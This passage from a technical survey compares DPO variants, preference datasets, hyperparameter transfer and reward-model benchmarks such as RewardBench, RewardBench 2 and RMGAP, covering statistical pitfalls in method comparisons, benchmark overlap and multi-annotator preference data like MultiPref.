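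$$S_{A,d} - S_{B,d} = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{A,d} - c_{B,d}) + \text{noise}$$

When two methods are compared on the same dataset, the dataset's own effect, $b_d$, cancels, but the interaction between method and dataset does not. A comparison on UltraFeedback alone therefore cannot show whether method A is better in general or only on UltraFeedback.

### Four variants of DPO

Geng and Lambert call the many methods that researchers published in 2023 and 2024 an "algorithm zoo". Four of them appear in most comparisons:

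- **IPO** (identity preference optimization) aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios instead of widening it indefinitely. Raheja and Pochhi describe it as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when the labels for a pair always agree.
- **KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs no pairs and learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.
- **SimPO** (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model, scores a response by its average log probability per token, and requires the chosen response to win by a set margin.
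- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) also drops the reference model, and combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference penalty in a single stage.

Some of these methods are more similar than their names suggest. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) rewrites training objectives in a standard form and finds that SimPO and ORPO are identical in that form.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that DPO may inherit the biases of its dataset. Variants of DPO can inherit them to different degrees, which is one reason to expect the differences between methods to depend on the dataset. DPO adds up log ratios over every token. If training raises the log probability of each token by 0.1, a 40-token response gains 4 and a 10-token response gains 1. SimPO averages over tokens, so both responses gain 0.1. The two methods may therefore learn different things from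 the helpful part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen response is usually longer, and from PKU-SafeRLHF, where it is usually shorter.

### Early evidence that data matters more

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. Its average score over a set of tests ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset. They also compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on five datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. They concluded that better preference data brought the largest improvements, followed by the choice of algorithm.

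The raw figures exaggerate the contrast, because the 9.5-point range is between the best and worst of 14 datasets, while the other figure is the gap between only two methods, and a range tends to widen as more items are compared. If scores are normally distributed, the range among 14 of them averages about 3.4 standard deviations and the gap between two averages about 1.1. Dividing by these numbers gives an estimated standard deviation of about 2.8 points for datasets and at most 1.1 for methods. Data still mattered more, but by a factor of perhaps two and a half rather than eight.

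Lambert, who worked on the study, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that DPO variants normally differ less than popular datasets do. TRL offered seven DPO loss functions at the time. He reported gains of 1.3 points from DPO on HH-RLHF, 2.9 from UltraFeedback, and 1.2 from switching to PPO on the same data. His wording leaves it unclear whether the 2.9 points come on top of the 1.3, so changing the dataset added either 1.6 or 2.9 points, both more than PPO added. But the study compared DPO only with PPO, so Lambert's claim about DPO variants rested partly on his own experience.

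### Later tests of the variants

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested the variants more directly by training models on UltraFeedback and the TL;DR summaries. They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the model). After this tuning, the advantages that earlier papers had reported often disappeared, and every method did about as well as DPO or worse.

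Results did depend on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO all do, or scores each one separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to how each loss interacts with prompt-specific biases. If they are right, a dataset with different biases should produce different gaps, but two datasets are too few to show how much they vary.

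Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 other methods, including all four described above, running each five times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. None significantly beat DPO on grade-school math problems after correction for the number of comparisons. Li estimates that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one point, but the experiment is too imprecise to support so small an estimate. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was not significant after the correction, so the experiment could have missed real improvements of several points.

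SimPO was the one clear outlier, scoring 11.5 points below DPO. But in a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, it ranked first of five methods, with 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. A poor setting may partly explain its earlier low score. Li lists a single value of $\beta$, 0.1, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* considered only 2.0 and 2.5 for the equivalent setting in SimPO.

The gap between methods also depended on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on the kind of problem used in training and by about half a point on harder mathematics. All of Li's preference pairs came from models' own attempts at 7,473 math problems. The study shows that rankings can change with model size and the choice of test, but it did not vary the data.

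### One procedure, five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the method fixed and changing the data. They applied the same DPO procedure, with the same settings, to five datasets and measured the results on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, math and programming. Their two main models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both of which had first learned from Tülu 3's example answers. The table shows average scores:

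| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, from the Tülu 3 project | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Djuhera's team used DPO to train on every dataset, including the ORPO dataset, which shares its name with a different training method. DPO raised Llama's score by 3.9 points with one dataset but only 0.1 with HelpSteer. Someone who tested DPO only on HelpSteer might have concluded that it hardly works.

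The averages combine large gains on some tests with large losses on others. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen gained almost as much in programming and lost nothing on the science questions. A dataset's effect can therefore depend on the model as much as a method's effect does.

TuluDPO was also the best of the five datasets for six further models, bringing the total to eight, but the order of the other datasets varied. The ORPO dataset beat UltraFeedback for three of the eight models and lost to it for five. With SmolLM-3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the ORPO dataset trailed UltraFeedback by 3.9 points and left the model worse than it was before DPO.

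TuluDPO's success may be due to its size rather than the quality of its individual pairs. It has about 270,000 pairs, several times as many as UltraFeedback, and the experiment did not control for size. Also, none of the 14 tests used a judge to rate open-ended answers, where preference training usually has its largest effect.

### UltraMix

Djuhera's team also used a reward model to check the order of each pair. Its scores matched the dataset's order for 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and the other three datasets. The match was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. In HelpSteer, the two responses often received nearly equal scores, so many of its pairs were of little use for training.

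They used these checks to build a new mixture, UltraMix, from the same five datasets. They kept a pair only if a language model rated its prompt as good or excellent and not very easy, and if the reward model agreed with its label. They then dropped the pairs whose chosen responses had the lowest rewards, with a much stricter cutoff for code, and removed duplicates. This left about 170,000 pairs. They later added 17,000 pairs on math and code and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning.

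The final version has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, and it produced the best score for all eight models. Llama scored 56.0 and Qwen 62.1, which is 2.1 and 2.5 points higher than with TuluDPO. These gains, made without changing the algorithm, are larger than PPO's best gain over DPO in the 2024 study, though the two studies used different tests.

Some of UltraMix's improvement may not carry over to other benchmarks. Its first version beat TuluDPO by only 0.2 points on Llama and lost to it on two of the smaller models. The researchers saw where it lagged, added pairs to address those weaknesses, and tested the new version on the same benchmarks. TruthfulQA, whose questions UltraFeedback originally contained, also contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement. Without TruthfulQA, UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO on Llama shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.7.

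### When the order reverses

To detect an interaction, researchers must vary the data and the method in the same experiment. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does this. Its authors had 30 models respond to UltraFeedback's prompts, then selected pairs of responses in nine different ways. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO, IPO and SimPO. Five of the nine ways are enough to show the pattern:

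- **DeltaQwen** always takes a large Qwen model's response as chosen and a tiny Qwen model's as rejected, without a judge.
- **DRTS** uses predicted scores, with some randomness, to find one response that is probably good and one that is probably bad. A judge then compares them.
- **MaxMin** has a judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- **Random** picks any two responses and has a judge compare them.
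- **UltraFeedback's method** scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three.

The table shows the average gain over the starting model on four tests, in percentage points, with the rank among all nine ways in brackets:

| Selection method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 (1st) | 9.8 (7th) | 14.5 (6th) |
| DRTS | 12.7 (2nd) | 15.8 (1st) | 18.1 (joint 1st) |
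| MaxMin | 11.1 (4th) | 15.1 (2nd) | 14.8 (5th) |
| Random | 4.6 (5th) | 12.3 (6th) | 16.6 (4th) |
| UltraFeedback's method | 3.6 (6th) | 13.5 (3rd) | 18.1 (joint 1st) |

DPO beats IPO by 3.9 points on DeltaQwen's pairs but loses to it by 9.9 on the pairs from UltraFeedback's method. The choice of training method also changes which dataset looks better, since DPO does better with DeltaQwen's pairs and SimPO does better with those from UltraFeedback's method.

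AlpacaEval 2 dominates these averages because its scores moved far more than those of the other three tests. Without it, the reversal is more complete, with DPO falling from first to last. On DeltaQwen's pairs, the average gains on the other three tests are 7.7 points for DPO, 4.9 for SimPO and 4.0 for IPO. On the pairs from UltraFeedback's method, they are 2.5, 5.3 and 4.1 respectively. The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since the four-test average for IPO and SimPO had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points across five random seeds.

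The authors think IPO and SimPO do badly on DeltaQwen because its responses come from only two models, which gives those methods too little variety. Unequal tuning is another possible cause. They chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback and used them for every dataset, so IPO's settings may have suited DeltaQwen's pairs poorly. They also searched a space of 96 possible combinations of settings for SimPO, compared with 12 for DPO. This larger search may partly explain SimPO's high scores, particularly since Gorbatovski and colleagues found no such advantage after careful tuning.

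Changing the prompts affected the results less than changing the selection method. The authors repeated the DPO experiment with prompts from Skywork's collection, from Tülu 3, and from UltraFeedback and Skywork combined. The same four selection methods took the top four places every time, although MaxMin overtook DeltaQwen on the Tülu 3 prompts.

Popular datasets don't always differ much either. When the authors trained with DPO on the original pairs from these four sources, the average gains ranged only from 3.7 to 4.4 points, a difference they considered too small to be significant. Djuhera's team had found a gap of 2.6 points between UltraFeedback and TuluDPO with a very similar starting model but more tests. Lambert's rule that datasets differ more than variants is therefore only a tendency, and the exceptions depend partly on which tests are used.

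### Do DPO's settings transfer?

A single method's results can depend heavily on its settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026) varied DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on Qwen3 models of five sizes. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in about 84.5% of direct comparisons, and the worst made the model worse than it was before DPO training.

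They then asked whether the best settings for one dataset also suit another. They trained each model on the Allen Institute's Dolci and on UltraFeedback, using the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of $\beta$. To measure the cost of borrowing settings, they used normalized regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score with borrowed settings}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

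All three scores are averages over 11 benchmarks for models trained on the new dataset. A regret of 0 means the borrowed settings are still the best of the nine, and a regret of 1 means they are the worst.

| Model size | Dolci's settings on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback's settings on Dolci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
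| 14 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ on each dataset was the worst on the other. The lowest learning rate and lowest $\beta$ worked best on Dolci, and the highest of both worked best on UltraFeedback.

This could easily distort a comparison between methods. Suppose a team tunes a new method on UltraFeedback and compares it with DPO, using DPO settings from a paper that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci. DPO would run with the worst of the nine combinations. The new method could win without being better, and its advantage could disappear in a rerun on Dolci.

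The results on the two datasets may differ more because of the datasets' sizes than because of the preferences in them. Training on Dolci took 2,031 steps and training on UltraFeedback only about 480, and a model that takes a quarter as many steps may need larger ones to change as much. Even if that is the reason, anyone who copied the settings from one dataset to the other would still get worse results. HelpSteer, a small dataset, might then also have done better in Djuhera and colleagues' experiment with settings of its own.

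The study also covers only one pair of datasets, with one run per combination. The winning settings were at the edges of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. Regret doesn't show how many points were lost. A value of 1 could mean a large drop or, if all nine combinations performed similarly, a trivial one.

Retuning need not involve training every setting to completion. On UltraFeedback, the ranking of settings on chat benchmarks after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final ranking, so a team could drop most of the weak settings early. Choosing the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs takes less compute but worked badly on Dolci, where the average regret was 0.53, roughly what one would expect from choosing at random.

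### How much do five wins prove?

Suppose that neither A nor B is better overall, and that on each new dataset A is equally likely to win or lose. A paper that uses one dataset will then report a win for A half the time. If the datasets are independent, the probability that A wins on all five of five is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{32} \approx 3\%$$

PPO beat DPO in all five comparisons. If each method had been equally likely to win each comparison, one or the other would have won all five with a probability of 1 in 16. The result is moderate evidence that PPO was better in that setting, but it gives little indication of how much better. The smallest gap was only 0.1 points, which a different random seed might have reversed.

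A sweep means less when many methods compete. If 20 new methods were all exactly as good as DPO, about ten would beat it on a single dataset. On five datasets, the chance that at least one of the 20 would win every time is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 47\%$$

if their results were independent of one another. Readers mostly see the methods that won, because researchers seldom publish the ones that lost. To meet the corrected threshold that Li used, a method would need nine wins out of nine.

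These calculations fail if the datasets come from common sources, because a quirk that helps A on one will probably help it on the others. TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, and UltraMix draws on both, so a method that wins on all three has won partly on the same pairs. In the extreme case, five datasets could fall into two groups, with the same method always winning on every dataset in a group. A would then win on all five a quarter of the time by luck.

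Most relationships are looser than that. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a method's advantages on any two datasets, then $n$ datasets give as precise an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five datasets and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 1.7. Adding more relatives barely helps, because even 100 datasets with that correlation are worth fewer than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the original five would be worth 3.6.

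None of the studies above estimated $\rho$, and knowing how two datasets were built is not enough to work it out. Two datasets with no prompts in common may still share a judge's biases. The datasets in *ActiveUltraFeedback* used the same prompts and drew on the same pool of responses, yet the ranking of DPO and IPO reversed. A sensible second dataset would differ from the first in its prompts, its responding models and its judge. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback differ in all three, so they make a reasonable pair despite their flaws, although a method with no real advantage would still win on both a quarter of the time.

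## Do reward model benchmarks draw on the same few sources?

Reward model benchmarks draw on the same few sources, mostly tests for chatbots rather than HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, drew more than 90% of its main pairs from existing evaluations, and at least three later benchmarks reused its prompts. RewardBench 2 replaced most of the old prompts with new ones, but language models still wrote nearly all the responses and determined many of the labels. Benchmark scores can help identify a bad reward model, but they are much less useful for predicting which of several good ones will train the best language model.

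### One item

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses in which someone has marked the best response to each prompt. The reward model scores each response separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the marked response scores highest.

One item in RewardBench 2 is a question about what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right response is that it is acute and scalene. The three wrong responses call it obtuse, two of them on the grounds that 80° is more than 90°. If a reward model gives the right response 1.2 and the wrong ones 0.9, 0.4 and 1.5, it fails the item because a wrong response scored highest, even though the right response outscored the other two. In a benchmark with two responses per item, the model would pass or fail depending on which wrong response was included.

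### What went into RewardBench

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 pairs in four main sections:

| Section | Pairs | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | AlpacaEval (290), MT-Bench (68) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | LLMBar (419), MT-Bench (37) |
| Safety | 740 | XSTest (404), Do-Not-Answer (136), new refusal data (200) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | HumanEvalPack (984), PRM800K (447) |

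LLMBar contains well-written answers to slightly the wrong question, HumanEvalPack pairs working code with buggy code, and PRM800K has solutions to math problems. All but the 200 new refusal pairs, 7% of the total, came from existing evaluations or datasets. HumanEvalPack repeats the same 164 problems in six programming languages, so the pairs are less varied than their count suggests.

Many researchers also use AlpacaEval and MT-Bench to test finished chatbots. A developer could choose a reward model for its accuracy on AlpacaEval's prompts, train a chatbot with it, and then report the chatbot's AlpacaEval score as if the two tests were independent.

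A fifth section, Prior Sets, consists of test pairs from older preference data: 6,192 from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, 221 from Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 1,741 from SHP and 9,000 comparisons of summaries. It has almost six times as many pairs as the other four sections combined, but it counts for little in the final score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

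Lambert and colleagues gave Prior Sets half weight because the older data was noisy and lacked clearly defined tasks, so the section determines one ninth of the score. Its four sources count equally, and Anthropic's two sets together contribute less than 6% of the score. One Chat pair affects the score about 200 times as much as one summary pair. Some later papers leave out Prior Sets, which raises the score of ArmoRM, a leading reward model, from 89.0 to 90.8.

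UltraFeedback influenced RewardBench less directly. The largest Tülu 2 model, which was trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, wrote the chosen responses in 95 of the Chat pairs. RewardBench also tested that model as a reward model, using its DPO log ratios as scores. It got 97.5% on Chat but only 52.8% on Prior Sets, barely better than guessing. Its Chat score may be higher partly because it wrote some of the chosen responses, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Zephyr, another model trained on UltraFeedback, had a similar one (95.3% and 52.2%).

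### What matching training data adds

Some reward models had trained on data from the same sources as Prior Sets. The table compares two of them with two Starling models, which had not, according to Lambert and colleagues:

| Reward model | Matching training data? | HH-RLHF, helpful part | SHP | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 66.9% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| PairRM, 0.4 billion | Yes | 64.8% | 58.7% | 71.2% |
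| Starling, 34 billion | No | 66.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| Starling, 7 billion | No | 63.6% | 61.6% | 64.6% |

Both models with matching data do better on summaries. The other two columns show no clear pattern, and the four models differ in size and design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the data.

The experiment by Cui and colleagues described in the first section gives a cleaner estimate. Their added human-labelled data came from these three sources, and the average gain of 4.2 points over four test sets works out at about 5.6 points on each of the three that matched those sources. A gain of that size on three of the four Prior Sets would add only about half a point to a RewardBench score.

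A reward model can also do well on data that matches its training data and very poorly elsewhere. In Lambert and colleagues' results, a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF had the highest accuracy of any model on Anthropic's helpful pairs, 75.7%, but scored 32.8% on Reasoning, well below chance.

### The overlap in Skywork's training data

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe two reward models trained on their collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. One of the models ranked first on RewardBench at the time. While they were writing the paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

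The suspect prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Magpie method gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible request, then answers it. If the model has memorized a test prompt, it may reproduce it as the request. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the prompts, but nobody confirmed this. Some of RewardBench's sources, including LLMBar, also contain prompts from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so Llama could have trained on the same text without anyone copying it from the benchmark.

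Liu and colleagues then ran the RewardBench team's script, which looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words, on their own data and on two other collections:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow mixture | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The RLHFlow mixture matched 27% of RewardBench's main prompts, more than Skywork's data did. But a match does not prove copying, because unrelated programming questions can easily share seven words in a row. In the first Skywork version, each matched test prompt had about eight matching training prompts, which could mean repeated copies or common phrasing. The script would also miss paraphrased prompts.

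Training on the cleaned data raised the smaller Skywork model's score from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger model's from 93.8 to 94.3. If the overlap had inflated the scores, they should have fallen. Removing the remaining matches as well made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences unlike those in RewardBench. The overlap was also in the prompts, and training on a question doesn't teach a reward model which of two unfamiliar answers the benchmark marks as better.

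The retraining is fairly good evidence that the overlap was not why Skywork ranked first. It was not a perfect test, because Liu's team also added a validation set to decide when to stop training, which could have changed the scores by half a point.

Repeated selection is a more plausible way to overfit. Choosing data or methods by their test scores can fit a model to a benchmark without copying any of its prompts. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. They also raised the larger model's score to 96.8 by further filtering and adding to the training data. They did not release that version, partly because they could not tell whether it gave better rewards or had overfitted to the benchmark.

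The same sources are still in use. *RightDiff* trained reward models on Skywork's collection and three other datasets, then tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. These tests are not independent, because RM-Bench takes its prompts from RewardBench and varies the style and length of the responses. They can still rank models differently. The best *RightDiff* model scored lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench, with 86.1% against 90.4%, but higher on RM-Bench, with 76.1% against 67.7%.

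### New prompts in RewardBench 2

RewardBench became too easy within months. Most leading models scored 60–70% at its release in March 2024, but an Interconnects post reported that the best had passed 90% by the time about 100 models had been tested. The post also acknowledged bugs in the dataset and said a second version was already needed.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They compared the prompts with 20 widely used tests and made sure there was no overlap. By their count, only one of the earlier benchmarks they reviewed had used unseen human prompts, a set of Chatbot Arena votes. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six domains:

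| Domain | Items | How the makers established the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered question |
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude both had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, and people checked the results |
| Math | 183 | Several models voted on the answer, and people checked it |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
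| Ties | 102 | The makers wrote questions with several right answers |

The Ties domain includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. In the other domains, each question has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25%.

Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, partly because of the change in format. The larger Skywork model scored 93.8% on the original. If it ranked each right-wrong pair correctly at that rate, and its errors were independent, it would choose the best of four responses with probability

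$$0.938^3 \approx 0.83$$

Its actual score was 75.8%. On these assumptions, the four-response format accounts for about 11 points of the 18-point drop, and harder questions for the other 7. The format would account for less if the model's errors tended to occur in the same items.

### What new prompts leave unchanged

A new prompt cannot have leaked into older training data, but the responses, judges and rules may still be familiar.

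Llama 3.1 70B was one of the models that wrote responses for five of RewardBench 2's six domains, and it wrote the responses in about 36% of the pairs in Skywork's first collection. This could matter because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. Training on the Tülu 3 preference data, which includes Tülu responses, further increased the preference for Tülu's writing. To limit this bias, Malik's team used responses from 20 models.

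GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 preference data and helped to label the benchmark's factuality and safety items. Reward models trained on the Tülu data beat those trained on Skywork's by 8.5 to 12.9 points on factuality, depending on the starting model, but trailed them by 5 to 9 points on safety. Sharing a judge with the benchmark might explain the Tülu models' lead on factuality, but it didn't give them one on safety. The subject matter of the training data was probably more important, since Skywork's collection includes a dataset devoted to safety.

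In one safety item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and only a refusal is marked correct. Some people would prefer an answer that explained the risks and how to reduce them. Each safety item has one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well. The original RewardBench guarded against this with 250 pairs in which the refusal was wrong.

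If RewardBench 2's new prompts measured something very different from the first version's, the two versions should rank reward models differently. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on both and found a correlation of 0.97 between the versions and 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and people's votes on Chatbot Arena. But three of the 17 were very weak models deliberately trained on swapped labels, and such outliers can produce a high correlation on their own. Without those three, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.90 between the versions but only about 0.46 between RewardBench 2 and the votes. For other developers' models, scores on the two versions were less closely correlated, which Malik and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting to the first.

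RewardBench 2 is also becoming development data. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 of its items to improve an evaluation method and tested it on another 1,263. The two sets share response models, judges and rules, so the test data was held out but not out-of-distribution.

### When the right response depends on the request

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, question the assumption that one response is best for everyone. For each of their 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses to the same question in different styles, and a language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. The four responses stay the same, and the prompt determines which is best. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal response suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases,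 to test whether a reward model ranks the responses the same way when only the wording changes.

The best of 24 reward models chose the right response out of four 49.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This format again makes the result look worse than scoring by pairs would. One Skywork model ranked 70.0% of individual pairs correctly but chose the best of four only 49.2% of the time.

Some models also rank differently on RMGAP than on RewardBench 2. A newer Skywork model built on Llama scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and a similar model built on Qwen scored 78.4%. On RMGAP, the Qwen version was ahead by 2.5 points. A single benchmark can therefore favor a reward model that is good at picking generally better responses over one that better follows what a particular user wants.

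The original questions came from existing tests, including XSTest, HumanEval and a collection of math problems, all of which also contributed to RewardBench. Rewriting the prompts makes memorized versions less useful. But language models wrote the responses and the final prompts, and other language models did most of the quality checks. Zhou and Li manually inspected a random 20% of the items. If a prompt suits two of the four responses equally well, even an excellent reward model will be marked wrong about half the time, so some of the errors may come from flaws in the benchmark.

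### Do higher scores lead to better language models?

The most direct test is to train language models with different reward models and compare the resulting models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with nine high-scoring reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each reward model selected preference pairs from the same pool of 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models from visitors to Chatbot Arena.

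The table shows seven of the nine, with RewardBench scores from Liu and colleagues and, for the smaller InternLM2 model, from *RightDiff*:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 92.2 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 90.8 | 1189 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 90.2 | 1173 |
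| OffsetBias, 8 billion | 89.4 | 1200 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 87.6 | 1204 |

Llama scored 1178 without the extra training, so four of these reward models, including the one at the top of RewardBench, produced no improvement. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.8. Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points, but the top and bottom rows differ by 31. Frick and colleagues also found a negative correlation. All nine reward models were among the best available and their RewardBench scores covered a narrow range, so the correlation does not mean that worse reward models are generally more useful.

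Frick's team built a benchmark, PPE, from Chatbot Arena votes and tests with checkable answers. They report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE scores and the quality of the trained models. With only nine models, the uncertainty range is about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 figure is also probably too high, because the team compared many possible measures on the same nine results. PPE had an advantage over RewardBench in this experiment because Chatbot Arena supplied part of the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the votes used to judge the trained models. Several members of the team had also helped to build the Athene reward models, which took the top two places.

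Malik and colleagues tested two other uses of reward models. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers. The strong correlation is unsurprising because the benchmark measures almost the same thing, how well a reward model picks the best of several fixed answers.

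The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a Tülu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu but trained only on Skywork's data | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
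| Three built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tülu and trained on swapped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three damaged reward models. Among the first nine, a 19-point difference on RewardBench 2 had no clear effect on the result. The three highest-scoring reward models brought little improvement, apparently because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. Tülu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so even a difference in later training mattered.

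Malik and colleagues therefore suggest that developers using PPO train a new reward model on top of their own language model, with the top reward model's training data and settings, rather than download the top model itself.

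## What do MultiPref and other new human-labelled datasets add?

MultiPref records four people's separate judgements of each pair of responses, so it shows disagreements that HH-RLHF, with one label per pair, cannot. PRISM, Community Alignment and HelpSteer3-Preference add a wider range of annotators, languages, responses and tasks. It is less clear whether training on any of them produces a better general-purpose model than training on older data, because few experiments have compared the two directly. Some researchers have used the new datasets alongside UltraFeedback rather than in place of it.

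### Four labels on every pair

MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, with responses from six models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227 annotators, while *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 189. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The dataset's makers chose the experts partly by education, such as a bachelor's or graduate degree.

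According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each annotator judged helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. Annotators also said whether their preference was clear or slight, and gave reasons. The dataset contains about 42,000 overall preferences.

One prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response takes 356 words to list the factors to consider, and the second takes 53 words to say that it depends on the person. The labels below are invented to show what four judgements might look like:

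| Annotator | Overall preference |
|---|---|
| Crowdworker 1 | Long response, clearly |
| Crowdworker 2 | Long response, slightly |
| Expert 1 | Long response, slightly |
| Expert 2 | Short response, clearly |

If only one of these people had judged the pair, the dataset would record either "long over short" or "short over long", and that label would look as certain as one on a pair where everyone agreed. The four labels suggest that about 75% of people prefer the long response, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ under the Bradley-Terry formula.

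Researchers still have to decide how to combine the labels. If Expert 1 had called the pair a tie, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) would count the tie as half a vote for each side, putting support for the long response at 62.5%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* leaves out ties, which would give 67%. A majority vote would record only that the long response was chosen. The description "trained on MultiPref" can therefore be as vague as "trained on UltraFeedback" if it doesn't specify how the labels were combined.

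### Taste or error?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues count preferences as diverging when annotators choose different responses and at least one of them has a strong preference. This happened in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. In 11%, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, as in the necklace example. The equivalent figures for HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier dataset, were 24% and 15%.

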